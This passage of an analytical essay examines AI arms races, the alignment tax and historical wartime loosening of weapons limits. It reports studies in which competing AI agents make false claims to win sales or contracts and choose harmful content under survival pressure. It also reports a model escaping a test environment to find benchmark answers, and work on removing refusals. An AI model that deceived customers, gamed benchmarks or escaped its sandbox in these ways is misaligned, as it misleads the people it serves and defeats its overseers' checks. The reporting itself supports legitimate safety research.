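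The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building. The essay treats this as an answer to Ash's main fear, but the harm from losing still affects how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose that W is 1, D is 9 and the risk of losing control is 20%. If the harm from losing to the rival is 1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If the harm is 3, it must be at least 62% sure. Restraint therefore doesn't require odds of doom as high as Ash claims, though Ash is right that the danger of a secret project makes restraint harder.

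A reader of the essay also objected that the person making the decision may see the prize differently from others. A leader who thinks superintelligence could save him from ageing and death might value winning very highly. That would raise his threshold for acceptable risk, so he might build at a risk that most of his citizens would refuse.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by starting from the racers' own premises, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, losing control of such a system would be a disaster for its owner, because the system could defeat any army. They argue that losing control would also be more likely, because a lead could be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

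The same premises imply that war is more likely. A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack its rival's data centres before the system was finished. If it could steal the technology instead, it would have less reason to attack, but then the race would give neither side a lasting lead. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

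Other researchers doubt parts of this. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China cannot credibly threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. If so, a race is less likely to provoke an attack, but the risk that it produces a system that escapes control is no lower. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could stabilise relations between the powers.

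Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low only because they make mutual restraint ten times as valuable as mutual racing, but it illustrates their point that imperfect verification can be good enough.

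They accept that a rational state may build a system that threatens everyone. In their example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own, so it builds. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the same reasoning would lead the United States to hold back.

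### A race already under way

All of this assumes that both sides could still choose to wait. The finance researcher David Tan drops that assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the model in which the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't deter the racers. The model starts with the race already under way, and each player expects that if it doesn't deploy its system, its rival will.

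Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each player and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other player expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

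With V = 10, π = 0.6, D = 30 and I = 1, the first to deploy expects −7 and the other player expects −12. It is therefore rational for a player that can only go first or second to deploy first, despite expecting a loss. Firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also deploy at an expected loss. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't attack can hope to avoid the disaster altogether, so it has a stronger reason to wait when war would be more destructive.

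The same payoffs produce a coordination game if neither player has to deploy, because both would get 0 by waiting, which is better than −7. Tan's argument and the August essay therefore differ over whether "nobody deploys" is still an option, not over what rational players do with a given set of payoffs. Tan replies that the coordination view describes a choice made before the race begins, and that once the race is under way a player has to assume its rival will continue. This seems too pessimistic if the players can still communicate and observe each other, but it is reasonable if they can't.

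The two views lead to different predictions about a limited AI disaster. If the race is close to a coordination game, such a disaster could raise both sides' estimates of the danger enough to make an agreement hold. Tan expects it to make little difference as long as the winner still takes everything.

Tan also gives a formula for the fear of a careless rival. If a player thinks its own system is safer, the advantage of going first increases by D(π_self − π_rival), where D is how bad it thinks a disaster would be and each π is the chance it gives that system of being safe. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". With D = 30, a player that gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's a 50% chance gains an extra 3. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to race. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer,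 although at least one of them must be wrong.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, model when two countries would race to build AGI and when they would cooperate. They assume that one of the two will certainly build it, but that each can choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both tend to speed up. When the risks seem larger, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still end up racing. Cooperation in this model means that both choose the slower pace, so neither has to give up AGI.

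*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. The incentives to compete become stronger when Root adds powerful new weapons, the possibility of a first strike, and repeated play. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The RAND papers therefore don't show that an AI race must be a prisoner's dilemma, or that it cannot be one.

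### The estimates that matter most

Whether haste is the lesser risk depends partly on how safe the rival's system would be, which a state can't easily judge. It can't inspect the rival's unreleased models, and its own developers benefit if it believes the rival's system would be unsafe. Ding finds that China often leads the world in aviation and nuclear safety, which is a reason not to assume that a Chinese system would be less safe. But a good record in those industries doesn't show that a country can control a superintelligence.

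It is harder to measure how much a rival's success would matter, because people disagree about what they would lose. A government might fear conquest, while its citizens might mostly fear a lower standard of living or foreign influence over their politics. In the example with two equal states, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.6 turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Arguments about a rival's intentions therefore deserve as much scrutiny as arguments about its technology, particularly when they come from companies that would receive funding to win the race.

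A higher estimate of the odds of disaster favours an agreement if both sides' systems are dangerous, but haste if only the rival's is. A government therefore can't decide whether to slow down based only on a general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. It needs to weigh how much safer another six months of work would make its own system against how much the delay would raise its chance of losing.

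Governments have the most control over the last estimate, their chance of detecting a rival that breaks an agreement. Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too easy, since even a few months' secret work could bring a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that other countries could see them. They also think inspectors could check such a project without learning much about the rest of a country's military, and that this matters because arms control often fails when inspections reveal too much. They acknowledge that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. It is also harder if a company trains its most advanced models in the same data centres that serve its ordinary customers, because satellite images can show the building but not what the chips are doing.

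Even good monitoring can fail late in a race. Tan's model suggests that monitoring eases the pressure on both sides while neither is close to success, but that a state which learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system at once. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits. In the example with V = 10, that share would have to be 48% for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they would have to concede much more to split the gains almost equally than to let inspectors in.

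## Whether less aligned agents win more

Hendrycks expects a company whose agent will break the law to beat one whose agent won't, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to lose money. The race models can't settle this disagreement because they are built on the assumption that safety reduces speed. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the related question of when an owner gains by hiring an unusually aggressive manager. More recently, researchers have trained AI models to compete and measured how much ability a model loses when its developer makes it safer.

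### Hiring someone more aggressive than yourself

In 1985 the economist John Vickers showed that a firm's owner can earn more profit by hiring a manager who cares about something besides profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when competing owners all choose their managers' incentives this way.

Suppose two firms make the same product. The margin on each unit (its price minus its cost) is 30 minus the total number of units they make, so if they make 20 units, each unit earns 10. The firms decide at the same time how much to make.

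If both managers care only about profit, each makes 10 units and each firm earns 100. If one owner also rewards sales, that firm's manager acts as if every unit brought in an extra 7.5. The rival manager knows the first will make more, and cuts back to 7.5 units to avoid pushing the price down further. The manager rewarded for sales makes 15. Profit per unit is now 7.5, so the first firm earns 112.5 and the second 56.25.

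If both owners reward sales, each does best with a slightly smaller reward of 6. Each manager then makes 12 units, and each firm earns 72.

| | Second manager wants only profit | Second manager is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First manager wants only profit | 100, 100 | 56.25, 112.5 |
| First manager is aggressive | 112.5, 56.25 | 72, 72 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. They would both be better off if both had ordinary managers, but an owner who went back to an ordinary manager while the other kept the reward of 6 would earn only 64.

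An aggressive manager helps the owner only if the rival knows about the aggression and makes fewer units in response. A rival that expected an ordinary manager would keep making 10 units. The aggressive manager would still make 15, so the margin would fall to 5 and the owner would earn 75, compared with 100 under an ordinary manager.

The owner also has to stick to the plan. Once the rival has cut back to 7.5 units, the owner would earn the most (about 127) by secretly telling the manager to make only 11.25 units. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back so far.

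Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. A company can rewrite its agent's instructions in a minute, and a rival usually can't read them. But a rival that deals with the same agent thousands of times will learn how it behaves, and if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can test it.

Aggression also has to make the rival yield, and whether it does depends on how the firms compete. When firms with slightly different products compete on price, a price cut by one leads the other to cut its own. Suppose each firm has no costs, and its unit sales equal 12 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. With managers who maximise profit, each firm would charge 8 and earn 64. If each owner instead hires the kind of manager who brings the owner the most profit, both managers are reluctant to cut prices, and each firm charges about 8.73 and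 earns about 66.6. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms behave more competitively if they compete on quantity and more like a cartel if they compete on price.

A gentler agent isn't necessarily better for outsiders. Customers do better when aggressive managers flood the market than when cautious ones keep prices high. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that the researcher Tian found two AI agents could coordinate their prices using strategic advice from another AI system.

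The theory gives a competitor a reason to want an agent known to be ruthless, as long as others respond by backing down, but no reason to want a misaligned one. The owner in the example chooses the manager's aggression and tells the rival about it. A misaligned system's departures from its owner's wishes are unplanned and often hidden, so its owner is more like the one who earned 75.

### Training models to win an audience

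An agent can also gain from bad behaviour more directly, by deceiving the people who choose between competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or story. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

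The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked their messages for misconduct. These were the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against original | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
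| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The trained model won more often in all six cases, and in five it also misled people more often. In one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so this was misalignment in the narrow sense. However, a seller who profits from such claims might not object to them.

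The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is for Llama trained with text feedback, where misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total.

A rise that small can't explain why Llama won so much more often. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the rise would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points by which Llama beat an even split. For Qwen's social media posts, the corresponding rise could account for at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A developer who filtered out the false claims might have kept most of the gain. El and Zou suggest looking for misconduct during training and suppressing it, though they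 warn that no set of checks will catch everything.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result. But both they and the simulated customers only read the pitches. Neither group received the products, so they couldn't find out whether a watch case described as silicone was actually silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

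The rise in misconduct also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who were described by facts such as age and income instead of a biography. The trained models again won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric increased. But on average, disinformation in the election task didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

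Each model learned by comparing two of its own drafts, so the training involved no rival company. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could have trained a model the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of training for approval than about what a company would do only because it had a competitor. Training for approval also contributed to OpenAI's flattering update.

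### When lying and harm pay

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts. Each agent had a private description of what it could do, and an AI client chose between two bidders based only on what they said. Even without permission to lie, each of the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-round bids.

Explicit permission led the agents to lie more but didn't help them much. When the bidders could argue with each other over several rounds, permission lowered the reported win rate in six of seven pairings and didn't raise it in the seventh. Practice, in which agents reviewed a bidding session and rewrote their own instructions, helped far more. In the version that allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% after practice and also told more lies. Ying and colleagues also found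 that deceptive tactics carried over to new kinds of contract better than honest tactics did.

The client in this experiment never found out whether the winner could do the work. That is realistic for a one-off purchase of something hard to judge, but much less so for a company that buys software every month.

Competitive selection can also make agents worse at their jobs even when the agents don't lie. In one version of the market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents that had not been told how payment worked came to use fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and to give less accurate answers.

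In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models acted as investors who chose memes to post to online communities and earned points when people liked them. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or mocked disabled people. When the researchers told the models that they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points.

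But this often didn't help them. Six of the ten models earned a lower return when they were trying to survive. GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes 61% of the time, up from 39%, and its return fell by more than 80%. Google's Gemma3-12B also chose more harmful memes, but its return more than doubled. When agents competed in tournaments, the more ethical ones finished higher overall.

Sakib and colleagues set the market's rules, so these results don't show that ethical behaviour is an advantage on real social media. They gave harmful memes the highest starting value in 70% of cases when the agent posted them to a sympathetic community, but gave moderators a 30% chance of removing them. With weaker moderation, different agents might have won. The models weren't given these numbers and seem to have overestimated the returns from harmful content. If companies make the same mistake, competition could push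 them towards weakly constrained systems that don't help them win.

### The price of leaving out hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone would be able to download. Moonshot had found that its models got better at hacking with more training, even though it hadn't set out to teach them this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the skill came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it released, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

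Moonshot then compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the removals. In each task, the model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint. It had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, the released version on 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

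So the removals reduced Moonshot's improvement over K3 by about a sixth. Without them, Moonshot would also have beaten an important rival on this test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model with public weights, which scored 85.7%. But Moonshot could still advertise a very good coding model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released version scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with and without the removals covers only hacking, however, so the unfiltered version may have been slightly better at ordinary coding too.

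Moonshot lost little through this kind of restraint because most of its customers don't need a model that can break into other people's software. A military hacking unit, or a security company that looks for flaws in order to fix them, would lose more. The restraint was also fairly mild, since, as Maier points out, a model that succeeds on 81% of these tasks is still very capable of hacking.

Moonshot also had reasons to be careful that had little to do with customers. It said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi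 model* (2026). Restraint may have helped the company with both governments. The case shows that a company in a close race can give up some performance and stay competitive, but we can't tell whether Moonshot would have removed more hacking ability if DeepSeek hadn't existed.

### What alignment training costs

The simplest way to measure the alignment tax is to test a model before and after alignment training and subtract the second score from the first, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning tests, under which the tax is zero if the model does at least as well afterwards. Neither measure includes sales lost to refusals or time lost to testing.

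Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found some of the largest losses of ability. They took models trained to reason through hard problems step by step and trained them further on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set of examples used a very short, fixed line of thought and then a refusal, while the other, called SafeChain, included much longer reasoning.

The short refusals made the main model much safer but much less capable, perhaps because they also taught it to stop thinking early. SafeChain reduced capability less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. With one model, LIMO, it lowered the score on a science test by 8 points, and harmful answers became slightly more common. The paper introducing SafeChain had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

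*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead compares the same model at different strengths of alignment. The effect on mathematical performance varied greatly between two models of similar size, but both gave more truthful answers.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of models with different goals. The researchers trained several models from scratch on the same general text, but gave one of them millions of additional synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of its training text. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

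| Training | Effect on safety | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | Harmful answers fell from 60% to 1% | −30.9 points, average of three reasoning tests |
| SafeChain, same model | Harmful answers fell from 60% to 31% | −7.1 points, same tests |
| SafeChain, a model derived from DeepSeek's | Harmful answers fell from 51% to 42% | −1.0 point, science test |
| Stronger alignment, Llama (*Flexible Realignment*) | +6.8 points on a truthfulness test | −2.3 points in maths, +0.2 in general knowledge |
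| Stronger alignment, Qwen (*Flexible Realignment*) | +4.7 points on a truthfulness test | −16.7 points in maths, −2.1 in general knowledge |
| Documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | At most −4 points, average of seven tests |

These losses range from almost nothing to half of a model's reasoning score, so speaking of a single alignment tax makes little sense. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Much of the loss seems to come from crude training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek-derived model lost so little reasoning ability from SafeChain because another DeepSeek model had written the examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026)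 applies a similar idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble what the model would have written itself.

The result from Tice and colleagues is the most encouraging for anyone worried about disobedient AI, because their training changed what the model chose to do, not just which questions it would answer. Misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. After all the models had received the same further training and were prompted to behave well, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. But these were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer about loyalty may still cut corners in a long coding project.

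### Refusals and delays

Refusals do not appear to suppress a model's general ability, since removing them has not made models noticeably more capable. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), removing refusals from 42 models changed their average scores on general tests by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and nearly all of them became less likely to refuse harmless requests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared models with and without refusals on an economic task that the original models never refused, and found no sign that the altered models were more skilled.

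For most customers, then, refusals are a problem mainly when a model wrongly turns down a harmless request. A developer can reduce these mistakes without making its model any more willing to do harm. But if a company asks an agent to post fake complaints about a competitor and the agent refuses, the developer loses the whole sale, however well the model does on general tests. The unconstrained agent in Hendrycks's example has its advantage in harmful tasks like this one, which ordinary benchmarks don't include.

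Delay may set a developer back more than lost ability or refusals do. The safety training that Huang and colleagues used took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight powerful chips, but finding out whether such training has worked can take months. Moonshot's Kimi models allow a rough comparison. Removing dangerous training data lowered Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test by 9.5 points, while the gap between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro was almost 48 points. If safety tests had kept the developer one version behind, it would have lost about five times as many points as it did by removing the data. Progress on other tasks may be slower, but the comparison helps explain why a company might happily pay for alignment training and still resist a three-month wait before release.

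### A fair test

To find out whether less aligned agents win more, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their alignment training. They could train one base model in several ways. One version would follow its owner's intentions and also refuse to harm outsiders. Another would be just as loyal but have few limits. A third would cut corners and hide this from its owner.

The researchers would then give these versions to competing owners and have the agents do work that companies and governments pay for. The agents might sell goods that customers could return, bid for contracts that they then had to carry out, or maintain software long enough for hidden mistakes to show up. The researchers would compare how much money each owner had left after refunds, repairs and fines. They could also tell only some owners what kind of agent their rivals were using, to test whether a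 reputation for aggression makes rivals back down.

Existing studies each use only part of this design. Tice and colleagues compare closely matched models, but on general tests rather than in competition. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares 12 leading models running businesses alone and among competitors. This shows how competition changes a model's behaviour, but not whether a better-aligned version of the same model would have earned less.

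A fair test would also need many contests. About 550 would probably be enough to detect an advantage of six percentage points in win rate, like Llama's in the sales experiment, but detecting a one-point advantage would take about 20,000. A company competing for millions of customers might still care about one point.

The loyal version with few limits might win while the version that deceived its owner lost. Competition would then favour having few limits but discourage misalignment, as the analogy with parochial altruism also suggests. If the careful version won only when customers could return goods or sue, the result would depend as much on consumer law as on AI. The researchers should also run the contest with the careful version entering the market a few months late, to account for the time its safety tests would take.

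## Whether war loosens limits on dangerous weapons

Governments faced similar choices in war long before AI. A government at war can drop a limit that protects foreigners, much as a company might deploy a weakly constrained system. It can also accept a weapon that endangers its own soldiers, which is the closest equivalent to tolerating a misaligned system, although gas and bombs have no goals of their own. In each case, it matters who bore the added risk and whether the government kept accepting it after the war.

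### Sinking ships without warning

In 1930 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board, and they reaffirmed the rule in 1936. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that obeying the rule could expose a submarine to attack by aircraft and other ships. The United States had a particular reason to support it, since German attacks on merchant ships had helped bring the country into the First World War.

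About four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had given the same order hours earlier, according to a book by the historian Joel Holwitt quoted in Navy Reads (2016).

The Navy could act so fast because some of its officers had already considered unrestricted warfare. In *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, Wisecup (2010) recounts that the Naval War College recommended it in March 1941. A board of senior officers rejected the idea, but Stark kept the paper. He knew that the State Department would never consent, so he didn't ask. He sent Hart a letter, and an officer explained the plan in person. There appears to be no record that any civilian leader took part in the decision.

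Merchant crews and passengers bore the added risk. By a postwar American count, US submarines sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships. The order made the work somewhat safer for submariners because they no longer had to stop and search their targets, but the Navy still lost 52 submarines in the war.

The rule remained law after the war, but nobody enforced it against the winners. At Nuremberg, the Allied tribunal found that German submarine commander Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 agreement, but it did not base his sentence on those violations. In the passage of the judgment that the history site PHDN reproduces, the judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who had told them that the United States fought the same way from its first day in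 the war.

### Gas at Loos

Early in the First World War, the British government rejected a proposal to use gas because it would violate the Hague Conventions, according to *Battle of Loos* on Kris Yotam's wiki. On 22 April 1915, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine at Ypres in Belgium. Britain condemned the attack, and by 3 May it had decided to use gas too. Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, wanted to "turn their own weapon against them".

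The British army first used gas at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September. Major Charles Foulkes, who led the gas companies, had about 5,500 cylinders of chlorine in the front trenches. He wrote in his diary that there was almost no wind and conditions were very bad for gas, but the French high command had insisted on an offensive and the army could not postpone the battle further. The gas helped the troops on the right to advance. Elsewhere it drifted back or lingered around the British trenches, and some cylinders leaked. In the first three days the army's own gas caused 2,639 British casualties, seven of them fatal.

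Foulkes's superiors had some idea of the danger. Sir Douglas Haig, whose troops were to make the attack, accepted the risk to them because he thought that without gas he would have to attack on a narrower front, where concentrated enemy fire would kill more of his men. In three weeks at Loos, the British had 59,000 men killed, wounded or missing, fewer than one in twenty of them because of their own gas.

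The British then reduced that risk while using much more gas. They replaced the faulty connections on the cylinders and introduced mortars and projectors that released the gas over the enemy's trenches. By the end of the war, artillery had delivered about 85% of all the poison gas, and shells let gunners release it miles from their own men. Britain, which had rejected gas on principle, launched 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks.

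### Why the gas stayed in storage

Faith's *Gas Warfare* mentions several postwar attempts at control, including the Geneva Protocol, which governments negotiated in 1925. The Protocol banned the use of gas in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate. In 1939 Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, and both prepared for the other to break its promise. Neither used it in battle against the other, even as Germany collapsed in 1945.

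Both sides held back despite several incidents that either could have used as an excuse for gas warfare. Legro describes how Polish forces used mustard gas against German soldiers at a bridge in 1939, and the German army chose to assume that Poland's high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate. By Legro's account, soldiers and about 1,000 civilians died in the port, many of the civilians from the gas. Keeping gas ready had therefore killed people on the Allies' own side of the front. The Allies tried to hide the cause and did not use the disaster as a pretext for a gas war.

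People who could not retaliate had much less protection. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China from 1937. Nazi Germany withheld gas on the battlefield but murdered millions in its camps, very many of them with gas. When reports reached London in 1942 that Japan was using gas in China, the British army preferred to play them down, because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India, which was poorly protected.

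### Weapons that must always work

Nuclear weapons present a different problem, because one accident could kill many of the owner's own citizens. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) explains the writer Eric Schlosser's point that a state wants a bomb that always explodes when ordered to and never otherwise. These aims can conflict, because every lock or switch that prevents an accident is another part that might fail in a war.

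American commanders usually gave more weight to "always". When civilian officials proposed coded locks in 1961, the military feared they would make the weapons less reliable, and a State Department memo summarised the Joint Chiefs' view as "all is well with the atomic stockpile program", according to Common Dreams (2014). President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe, where allied pilots had American bombs on their planes. But America's own Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977, according to a former launch officer quoted in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014).

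Accidents had already shown how close nuclear weapons could come to exploding by mistake. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One of them opened its parachute and went through most of its arming sequence on the way down, as it would have in a real attack. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented it from exploding. Parker Jones supervised nuclear safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In a 1969 document quoted by Connecticut Public (2013), he wrote that this simple switch had stood between the country and "a major catastrophe".

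Two more bombers crashed on or near the territory of American allies and partners. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares, in Spain. Three of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs fell on land and one fell into the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed onto the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, with four bombs on board. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives inside some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. After Thule, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

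### Sixteen years of delay

Engineers at Sandia were by then working on a better design called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It puts the parts that detonate the bomb behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A device called a strong link blocks the way in and opens only when it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier, a weak link is built to fail early in a fire, so the bomb becomes useless before the heat can damage the strong link. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) also lists explosives that are much harder to set off by accident and cores that resist fire.

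New weapons could have these features, but thousands of older ones did not. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. Its engineers brought a board of circuits damaged by fire and crushing. Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official who had worked at Sandia, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe," according to people Schlosser interviewed.

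The government delayed for years. One of the weapons that most worried the engineers was a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood fuelled and loaded beside runways, where a fire was a real possibility. In 1990, after the laboratory directors had testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* had exposed the problem, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on those bombers in peacetime (National Security Archive, 2022).

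It is hard to say how much of this delay rivalry with the Soviet Union caused. Rivalry explains why the bombers stood loaded. It also explains why the Navy decided in the 1980s to leave the safer explosive out of a new submarine warhead, since the extra weight would have shortened each missile's range or reduced the number of warheads it could carry. But some of Sandia's managers opposed modifying the old bombs because that would suggest the laboratory had been wrong about their safety for years, and because they wanted to spend the money on new research. Air Force officers took offence when engineers called one safety device a "goofproofer". These objections could have arisen in a country without a rival. The ban came as the Cold War was ending, which fits the idea that a weaker rival makes caution easier, but the newspaper reports and pressure from Congress may explain it just as well.

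### Lavender

In a more recent case, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officials, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to identify people to kill. It rated people by how many incriminating features they had, and a high rating made someone a potential target. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* summarises the allegations that the system marked about 37,000 people and that internal checks found at least 10% of its targets had no apparent connection with Hamas.

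If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Human review would have caught few of these errors if it worked as the officials described. They said officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone, and mainly checked that the target was male. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes one source who spent about 20 seconds on each person. At that speed, one officer working 40 hours a week could approve all 37,000 names in about five weeks.

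The Israeli military denies much of this. Tara John reported for CNN that it did not dispute the tool's existence but denied using AI to identify suspected terrorists. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

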